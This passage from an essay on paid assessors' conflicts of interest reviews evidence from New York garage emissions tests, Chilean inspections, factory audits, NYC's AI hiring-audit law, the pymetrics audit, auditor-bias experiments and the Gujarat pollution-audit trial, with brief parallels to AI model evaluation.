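New York State fixes the price of an emissions test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study), so garages cannot compete by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used 28 million tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010 to examine whether garages competed on leniency instead. About 93 per cent of the tests were passes. Each additional site within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points, which means that roughly one in every hundred tests that would have been failures became a pass.

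With 28 million tests, even a trivial difference between neighbourhoods can be statistically significant, so the size of the average effect proves little. The argument that cheating occurred depends on where the effect appears.

| Cars or sites | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby site, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from model year 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About zero |
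| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | About zero |
| Established sites | +0.07 |
| Sites open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Sites that test only their own fleet | No increase |

The first two rows are the most persuasive. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can erase the stored faults just beforehand. Erasing them also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the engine. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unset, but later cars were allowed only one, which made the trick harder. Competition between garages affected only the older cars. Honest explanations, such as better service where garages are close together, would apply to the later cars too.

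The fleet sites belong to police departments, universities and utilities, and have no customers to lose. Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to shop around. New garages were stricter than established ones where they had no rivals, but became lenient fastest as the number of rivals rose. Three-quarters of the new garages closed within two years, so few could expect to benefit from a reputation for strictness.

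In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages, some undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Those 175 penalties equal about 1.5 per cent of all the sites in the study, and probably somewhat more of those open that year. In the earlier model, a garage weighs roughly this yearly risk of losing its licence against the income from lenient passes. The owner of a 2006 Jeep might spend $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, about half of it gross profit for the garage, so the profit from a modest number of loyal customers could outweigh the risk.

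Competition in New York was already intense, which may explain why one more rival mattered so little. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, and about half the markets have only one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, analysed over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor entered, a car's chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so garages turned away about half as many polluting cars as before. The effect was largest where a monopoly ended, and further entrants added little. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already compete.

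These results support the prediction by Bolton and his co-authors that a second assessor can make reports worse. The studies of Fitch's entry had left that in dispute. The evidence is not quite as strong as an experiment's, because the government mostly added firms where the number of cars was growing, and pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened. Barahona and colleagues think the existing firms were preparing for a rival they had known about for a year, but something else about these towns may also have been changing. They also report that air pollution rose by about 20 per cent after a new firm opened, though growth in traffic could account for some of that.

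They recommend choosing a single firm for each area by public tender. They found that inspection stations with a monopoly were no dirtier or worse run, although inspections took longer. A monopoly suits a service in which the state sets the price and can revoke the concession. It would be harder to justify for assessors who have to invent new tests, since a monopolist might have little reason to improve them.

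### Factories that pay for their own inspection

Clothing and electronics brands send inspectors to their suppliers' factories to look for unsafe buildings, unpaid overtime and child labour. Either the brand or the factory pays for the inspection, and the same inspection company may work for either side. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these inspections in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the brand did.

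Payment was only one influence on what auditors reported. They also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had been to the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. In their review *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel argue that assessors' reports depend on their training and social ties as well as on who chooses and pays them. A brand that paid the auditors itself but kept sending the same poorly trained team would therefore fix only part of the problem.

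The difficulty is that nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality helps to show why this matters. Suppose a factory has *n* violations, and the auditor finds each with probability *d* and reports what they find with probability *r*. On average the report will list

*n* × *d* × *r*

violations. A report listing 7.2 on average could come from a factory with ten violations and an auditor who finds 80 per cent of them and suppresses a tenth of those. It could equally come from a factory with nine violations and an auditor who finds 80 per cent and reports them all. Training should mainly raise *d*, and the source of payment should mainly affect *r*. But the factories that pay for their own audits may also differ in *n*. A factory confident of its record might volunteer to pay, or a brand might pay to inspect the suppliers it worries about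 most.

The finding about repeat visits is ambiguous in a similar way. Factories may fix problems between visits, although they should then look better to a new auditor too. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, which would be closer to acquiescence, or may check less carefully because the factory was fine last time, which would be closer to carelessness. Either could lower the number of reported violations, so the count alone can't distinguish them. Hubbard could compare the garages' results with the state's roadside tests. Factory audits rarely have an outside measurement like this, although researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat later arranged back-checks of factories' pollution readings as part of an experiment.

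### New York's bias audits

In 2021 New York City applied the client-pays model to software by enacting Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, such as programs that score CVs or recorded interviews, when employers rely on them heavily in hiring or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

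The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 42/50, or 0.84. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool, although a rejected candidate's lawyer might use it as evidence of discrimination.

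The employer is responsible for getting the audit done, but the software's vendor often commissions it and lets many customers rely on the result. Either way, a business that wants the tool to stay in use pays the auditor. The city's rules disqualify auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, or who helped build the tool, but being paid for the audit does not disqualify them.

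*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The client and auditor may also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose this. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits made under the law and built software to run the required tests. Their experience suggests that much of the legal minimum is routine calculation, which is a strength, because anyone with the same data could repeat it. But they also found problems with the reliability of the data and the groups it covered, which repeating the calculation would not reveal. They argue that the law requires too little, but they run Eticas, an audit firm that sells a broader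 audit, so they have a financial interest in that view.

The public has seen few of these audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit, because some used no such tool and others could decide that theirs fell outside the legal definition. Outsiders cannot tell which employers were exempt and which broke the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have posted them.

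Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective system of auditing. Auditors had trouble getting data from vendors and employers, interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools covered. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, and some interviewees had services to sell. But the interviews can explain what Wright and colleagues could only see from outside. An auditor who needs the client's data has little leverage when the client is free to decide that it doesn't need an audit.

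The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called its enforcement ineffective and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. A notice from his office, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), adds that the department had particular difficulty enforcing the law when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

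The state Comptroller's review rechecked the regulator's work, and a gap of 17 to 1 is too wide to explain by differences of judgement. Even so, these are only possible violations, and uncertainty over which tools the law covers affects the Comptroller's count too. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. In early 2026, law firms and compliance advisers were telling employers to expect stricter enforcement, but these firms earn money from worried employers, and the department's promise is not yet evidence that enforcement has improved.

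### The pymetrics audit

Before the law took effect, Pymetrics arranged an unusually open audit of its own. The company sold employers a screening service in which job applicants played games and a model scored them. It claimed to test each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it and to retrain models that fell short. A team of computer scientists at Northeastern University examined that claim, and *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the results. Pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university, under an agreement that let the auditors publish an unfavourable result.

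The team had access to the company's code and data, and confirmed that pymetrics tested its models as it claimed. But it asked narrower questions than a job applicant would, and did not establish whether success at the games predicts success at the job, or whether applicants with disabilities had a fair chance. The four-fifths rule is also an incomplete test of discrimination, since a tool can satisfy it and still reject good candidates for bad reasons.

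Testing before use can also overstate a model's ratio. If a company trains several models and keeps one that clears 0.8 on its test data, that model may have passed partly by luck, and its ratio could be lower with real applicants. A bond issuer gains in a similar way by publishing the best of several honest ratings. An audit that confirms the company ran the test would not show this difference, so somebody would also have to check the results after employers began using the model.

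The audit's publication also drew criticism. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the academic paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues that followed in 2021, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. A reader could reasonably ask whether an auditor who writes a paper with the client is still independent. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, argues more broadly against company-funded evaluation, drawing on medicine and public health, where researchers have long treated such funding as a serious conflict of interest. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, by Alex Engler of Brookings, argues from early audits in this market that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

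The defence of the audit is that the auditors said what they were checking, who paid and what they found. The audit report carries only the names of the Northeastern team, and Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, put materials from the project online so that others could judge it. The auditors' narrow claim is also easier to verify than a declaration that the product was fair, which nobody would have known how to check. Critics are right that the audit covers little of what matters to applicants, but that is a reason to commission more audits with different questions and does not make this one unreliable.

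### Accurate reports that mislead

A lenient garage has to record a false pass, but the client of a hiring audit can get much the same benefit without anyone making a false statement, for example through the choice of data. Suppose a vendor pools the records of ten employers, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool selects 50 per cent of men at every employer, but it selects 45 per cent of women at nine of them and 25 per cent at the tenth. The pooled rates are 50 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women, an impact ratio of 0.86. The tenth employer could post that figure even though its own ratio is 0.5, and every number in the report would be correct.

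A narrow audit question can also let a client misrepresent itself. An auditor may verify only that a company runs its bias test as described, and the company's sales team may shorten this to "independently audited for bias". The auditor has not lied, and a careful reader could find the audit's limits in the report, but a personnel manager choosing software may never open it.

It is even simpler for an employer to publish nothing. Imagine 100 employers that commission honest audits, 30 of which produce ratios below 0.8. If those 30 employers decide that their tools fall outside the law and post nothing, every published audit will show a ratio of at least 0.8. The public record will then make the tools look much fairer than they are, even though each auditor did the job properly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the rules for algorithm audits do not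 always require disclosure of the report. A frontier AI company has a similar option if it decides what its outside evaluators may publish.

Penalties for false reports would not cover any of this, because none of it is acquiescence, deception of the auditor, carelessness or honest error. An investigator who read all the auditors' emails might find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, a reader needs to know which audits clients commissioned and what they asked the auditors to leave out, and at present the client usually decides whether to disclose this.

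## What experiments show about who pays and who checks

In the records of bonds, cars and factories, clients and assessors mostly chose each other, so a lenient report could come from the payment or from the kind of client that arranges to pay. An experimenter can separate these explanations by giving every assessor the same evidence and deciding at random whom each one works for. Experiments can also help show whether an assessor who signs a false report knows it is false or has come to believe the client, which emails and working papers often leave unclear.

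Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias spoils more audits than corruption does. People who want a conclusion to be true look for flaws in the evidence against it and accept the evidence for it, without noticing that they treat the two differently. Auditors have many opportunities to do this because many figures in a company's accounts are estimates and auditors work closely with the managers. The threat of prison can deter only deliberate lies, and according to a summary by Martin, the article predicted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

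*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman and two colleagues, 1997) goes further, arguing that auditors cannot be impartial while managers hire and pay them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used a process they called "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far they have compromised themselves.

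This account makes a prediction that the economic models do not. Suppose someone offers an assessor money for an accurate answer that the client will never see. An assessor who has been lying should tell the truth, but one who is convinced by the client's figure will repeat it.

### Paying for a private answer

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this with 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller for a company called E-Settle, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller each stated what they thought the company was worth, their agents endorsed the figure or suggested changes, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

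Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that.

In private estimates, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, even though both groups had read the same pages and had nothing to gain from exaggerating.

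The agents had some idea that their role had affected their valuations, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the professors'. Sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $890,000, but they were at least $2.9 million too high. In a follow-up experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

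Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a smaller fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. The agents on a flat fee were biased too, and the payment scheme did not significantly affect the private valuations. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to an interested party affected the agents' beliefs more than money did. If they are right, a flat fee would not make an assessor impartial if the assessor still had a client to please.

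However, there were only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and payment scheme, so the experiment could easily have missed a fairly large effect of pay. The follow-up experiment, which varied how well agents knew their clients, had the same weakness. Agents who never met their clients were off by $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but that difference may be due to chance.

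The private valuations also don't prove that the agents believed them. Each agent had already given the client a figure, and some may have wanted to stay consistent with it. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that working professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent. The agents were also helping one side in a negotiation, which makes them more like Laby's dependent gatekeepers, such as lawyers, than like auditors.

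### Auditors with a client to please

People who answer a newspaper advertisement may not behave like auditors, because they have no licence to lose and nobody will sue them if they are wrong. Moore and colleagues regard this lack of any threat of punishment as perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real audits. But they doubt that the threat cancels out the pressure on professionals to please clients, because a displeased client is an immediate problem, while a lawsuit is distant and uncertain.

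They also ran an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms, with five years' experience on average. Each auditor judged five short cases in which the accounting was doubtful and the rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer had counted all the membership fees it received in a year as that year's income, even though some memberships lasted three years or a lifetime. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that an outside investor had hired them to examine the company's accounts.

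Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is less than half a case per auditor across the five cases. But a sentence or two in the instructions produced all of it, without any real client, fee or working relationship. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

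The experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth, because the auditors working for the investor may have been too harsh. It also does not show that the bias was unconscious, because an auditor might deliberately give a client the benefit of the doubt, and nobody paid these auditors for an accurate private answer. The valuation experiments did pay participants for accuracy, but those participants were not professional auditors.

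Moore and colleagues also varied the order of the questions. Some auditors saw the company's proposed accounting first, and others had to work out the right figure before deciding whether to approve it. The order made no significant difference, which suggests that making auditors commit to a figure before they hear the client's may not protect them.

*Auditor's Dilemma*, from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, describes a later study by Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio of how auditors regard their clients. The participants were 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions. They reviewed a case that contained problems such as outright errors and difficult judgements, and proposed corrections to the accounts. In one version, the client's managers asked them to bear in mind that the company was discussing a merger. In another,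 the managers told them to waive further corrections and said that the auditors' future engagement depended on the merger going through.

Auditors who identified more with the client proposed smaller corrections, as did those who received the explicit threat. But auditors who felt pressure so intense that it threatened their self-image as independent professionals proposed larger ones. Koch and Salterio found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2003 experiment with American auditors. Their paper appeared in *The Accounting Review* in 2017, according to Newswise.

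The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a fully randomised experiment, because Koch and Salterio measured how much the auditors identified with the client and how much pressure they felt, rather than assigning these at random. An auditor who finds a client's accounts reasonable may identify with the client more as a result. Still, the reaction to heavy pressure suggests that a tactful client may get more out of an auditor than a threatening one. A tactful client also leaves less evidence. Enron's complaint about Carl Bass was noted in Andersen's files, but an auditor's goodwill towards a client would leave no record.

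Salterio blames how audit firms have marketed themselves since the 1980s, when deregulation allowed them to advertise and to approach each other's clients. Firms began to measure client satisfaction and encourage staff to see things as the client does. "I've never met an auditor who wants to be bribed," he says, but he has met many who identify with a client's managers. On his account, part of the problem is how firms are managed, which partner rotation doesn't change.

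### Telling users, or letting them choose

The cheapest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let users adjust for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Participants earned money for accuracy and received advice, but some of the advisers earned more when the estimate was high.

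Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more, and people did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Some advisers may have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate, and others may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both reasons in later experiments.

The effect on the listener depends on which changes more. Let *b* be the amount by which the adviser overstates the value, and *d* the amount the listener takes off. The listener's remaining error is

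*b* − *d*,

so disclosure helps only if it raises *d* by more than it raises *b*. As an invented example, suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the listener takes off $1, which leaves an estimate of $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the listener takes off $3. The estimate is now $25, so the warning has made it worse.

Listeners struggle to discount advice correctly because they would need to know how tempted the adviser was and how far they gave in. Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an older study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone numbers and treated the result as a date. They then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses followed the phone numbers, which they must have known were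 irrelevant.

Investors have the same difficulty with auditors' fees. Enron disclosed what it paid Andersen for non-audit work, but shareholders could not tell from that figure how much to discount Enron's reported profits.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy review research in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* on laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. Doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic, after the state passed such a law. A federal law in 2012 barely changed the average payment, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, the amounts fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure may therefore discourage people with minor conflicts of interest but not those with serious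 ones.

Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original experiment and so is not a neutral judge, but the point is a good one. Users can ignore a report if they know the assessor is lying, but if they suspect a sincere assessor of some bias, they have to guess how large it is.

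Deck and Tracy's own experiment adds competition between advisers, and they suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the clients in their experiment are the people who use the advice, whereas a company's auditor competes to please the company it audits. Records from New York's garages suggest that more competition of that kind can make assessors more lenient.

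Another remedy is to let users hire the auditor. Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike tested this in *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?* (2004), using experimental markets where either managers or investors chose the auditor. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors chose them. This fits the view that the power to hire and dismiss auditors matters, but a large company's scattered shareholders could not use that power as easily as a few investors in a laboratory.

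### The Gujarat trial

One field experiment, in the Indian state of Gujarat, took the choice of auditor away from clients. Highly polluting plants there must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors visit about once in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings. The High Court created the system in 1996 because it thought the regulator's own inspections were failing, but it let the plants hire and pay their auditors.

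The system had formal safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams and could decertify any that filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. The regulator gave them only a cursory review, and industry went to court to abolish the audit requirement, partly because the regulator ignored the results.

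Audit prices already suggested that auditors were leaving out some of the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At the average price, an auditor would lose money on a proper audit.

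The auditors could hardly have charged so little unless many of them skipped some of the measurements and made up the readings. An auditor of company accounts may accept a loss in the first year because later audits cost less to carry out, but that explanation does not fit well here, since these auditors had to take new samples and pay for laboratory tests every season. A plant that wanted only an acceptable report had no reason to pay for the missing tests. Anyone who knew the laboratory charges could have noticed that tests were being skipped without checking any readings, though they could not have told from the price alone which readings were false.

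Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 2009 and 2010. Their sample contained all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that met their criteria for a required audit by a private firm. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
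| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | Little oversight | Unannounced back-checks of a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the back-checks |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Their colleges were not allowed to audit these plants, so the staff had no business to win from them. Late in the second year, they also back-checked a sample of plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

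### False passes just under the limit

Under the old rules, misreporting was clearest in the readings for particles in chimney gases. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit and that 73 per cent fell in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19 per cent of plants fell in that band and 59 per cent were above the limit.

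The back-checks did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They should have if the bunching had an honest cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or the government setting a limit that most plants could barely meet. The back-checks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to flatter the client would not have made a clean plant look dirtier, but one who had not taken a sample could have written down a figure just below the limit for any plant.

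Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings were within the limits. Auditors reported compliance for a further 29 per cent, which Duflo and colleagues count as false passes. If auditors rarely reported a compliant reading as over the limit, they were passing about two in three readings that should have failed.

Some of the plants that passed might have met the limit on the day of the audit, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the visit. But this would not explain why so many readings fell just under the limit. It also fits poorly with the results under the new rules. Plants under those rules had more reason to clean up for a visit, which should have widened the gap between their auditors' readings and the back-checks, but the gap shrank.

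The new rules cut false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings, but some false reporting continued. For particles in chimney gases, auditors still put 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many of them stayed above the limits.

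The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore risked the most from an accurate report. Where a regulator never punishes anyone, better audits might not reduce pollution at all.

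The average fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had violated the rules before and their other samples were also bad.

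About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either set of rules, although the regulator could close them for it. Some claimed to be exempt, as employers in New York can do under the city's hiring law. Better incentives for auditors did not significantly change how many plants submitted audits.

### The same firms under two sets of rules

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new rules, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit, and the pollution levels they reported were 0.13 standard deviations higher. This makes it unlikely that the new rules worked simply by attracting more honest firms. The extra income can't explain the change either, because it would have given a firm more resources for all its audits.

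The evidence is weaker when the outcome is the difference between the same firms' readings and the back-checks. The estimate points the same way, at 0.15 standard deviations, but there were far fewer back-checks and the result is not statistically significant. The comparison is still useful. Plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, and those under the rules were becoming cleaner, so their auditors' higher readings were probably more accurate.

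"The same auditor" here means the same firm. A firm with several teams might have sent more careful people to the plants where it expected back-checks. The comparison therefore shows that a firm can change how it reports when the rules change, but not that any individual auditor changed.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial cannot show how much each part of the new rules contributed, because every plant under them got all the parts at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to be useless alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without back-checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If there are back-checks but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And an auditor whom the regulator assigns at random will skimp on tests if the fee does not cover them.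 Anyone who copied a single part, such as pooled funding for AI evaluators, could not count on getting Gujarat's results.

Accuracy pay is the only part of the new rules with some separate evidence of its effect, because it began in the second year. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell from season to season, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend and to the plants under the old rules, apparently because auditors became more willing to report bad readings.

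But other things changed at the same time. The researchers reassigned auditors to plants at the start of the year, and more firms took part. They also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how the accuracy formula worked. An auditor who saw how far those readings were from the back-checks might have become more careful even without a bonus. Duflo and colleagues had no first-year back-checks at plants under the old rules, so they could measure only the change in reported pollution, not the change in accuracy relative to those plants.

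Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check of one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The higher fee may have mattered less than it seems. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor who switched from inventing readings to measuring them would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. The increase made honest work affordable for many auditors, but on average it did not quite cover the added cost.

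On 23 January 2015, Gujarat's regulator responded to the trial by adopting random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes and backed this one. 3ie's account does not mention paying auditors from a central pool or for accuracy. If the regulator left those out, we cannot tell from the trial how well the reform should work, since a plant that pays its assigned auditor directly might still find ways to reward a favourable report.

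Duflo and colleagues warn that in a permanent system, unlike in a two-year trial, the back-checkers could eventually start colluding with the auditors. Their estimate that the trial produced about $7,300 in benefits per plant for $1,300 in costs is tentative and depends on the back-checkers staying honest. The trial covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles, in two regions of one state, with a regulator that was willing to punish the worst offenders. Auditors of large companies take longer to learn a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest they might need assignments longer than a year.

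### Whether incentives can reach a biased judgement

Duflo and colleagues treat their trial partly as a test of Bazerman's view that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The firms that worked under both sets of rules changed their reports when their incentives changed, so incentives clearly affected false reporting in Gujarat. This result does not contradict *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, which says auditors cannot be impartial while managers hire and pay them. The new rules stopped the plants from hiring or paying their auditors.

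The trial is also a poor test of unconscious bias because so much of the false reporting must have been deliberate. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows it is invented, whereas an accountant who agrees with a client's valuation of a doubtful asset may have sincerely reached that conclusion after looking at all the evidence.

Both the Gujarat auditors and the agents in the valuation experiments could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the bonuses were similar in size relative to the fee. Agents on a flat $9 could earn another $3, a third more, and in Gujarat the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 39 per cent of the average fee. The auditors' readings moved much closer to the truth, but the agents' valuations stayed far apart. One likely reason is that the auditors knew they could earn the bonus by taking the samples and reporting the results. The agents were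 already trying to be accurate and could not tell how biased they were.

Paying auditors for accuracy may therefore do more to stop invented measurements than to correct sincere misjudgements. It also requires a second measurement to compare with the report, and pollution is much easier to measure again than most of what auditors judge. Where nobody can repeat the measurement, a regulator could still test for bias by giving the same file to several assessors, telling some that the client had hired them and others that an investor had. If those who thought they worked for the client were consistently more lenient, the regulator would know that the hiring arrangement was distorting the assessors' judgement, even if it could not tell which of them were right.

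## When an assurance claim can be checked, in accounts and in AI models

Few people who rely on a paid assessor can arrange back-checks like those in Gujarat. An investor cannot recount a company's stock, and a hospital that buys software built on an AI model cannot repeat the tests the developer arranged before release. An assessor's chance of getting away with a false report therefore depends a good deal on the kind of claim it contains.

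### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by consuming it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, with repairs as a typical example. A driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

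In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) attribute the problem to experts knowing better than customers what the customers need. An expert can do too little (undertreatment), do unnecessary work (overtreatment), or bill for work they never did (overcharging). In a Swiss study they cite, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations.

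Which of these should worry a customer depends on what the customer can observe. Suppose a driver pays only if the car runs but cannot see what the mechanic did. The mechanic then has no reason to do too little, but can make a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one. If the driver asks to keep the old part, the mechanic can no longer bill for a replacement that never happened, but may still replace a part that was fine.

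In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market keeps experts honest if customers have similar needs, if it makes sense to have the same expert diagnose and fix the problem, and if customers can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Every earlier model they reviewed assumed verification or liability in some form. The theory therefore gives users little reason to expect honesty when they can neither see the work nor prove that it was bad.

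Users of audits often can't tell what work the auditor did. An auditor can run too few tests, run more than the risk justifies, or charge for hours nobody worked, and the signed opinion looks the same in each case. This allowed BF Borgers to sell its opinions to hundreds of companies.

A driver can at least ask the mechanic for the old part, whereas investors have no right to see the auditor's working papers.

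### How much fraud stays hidden

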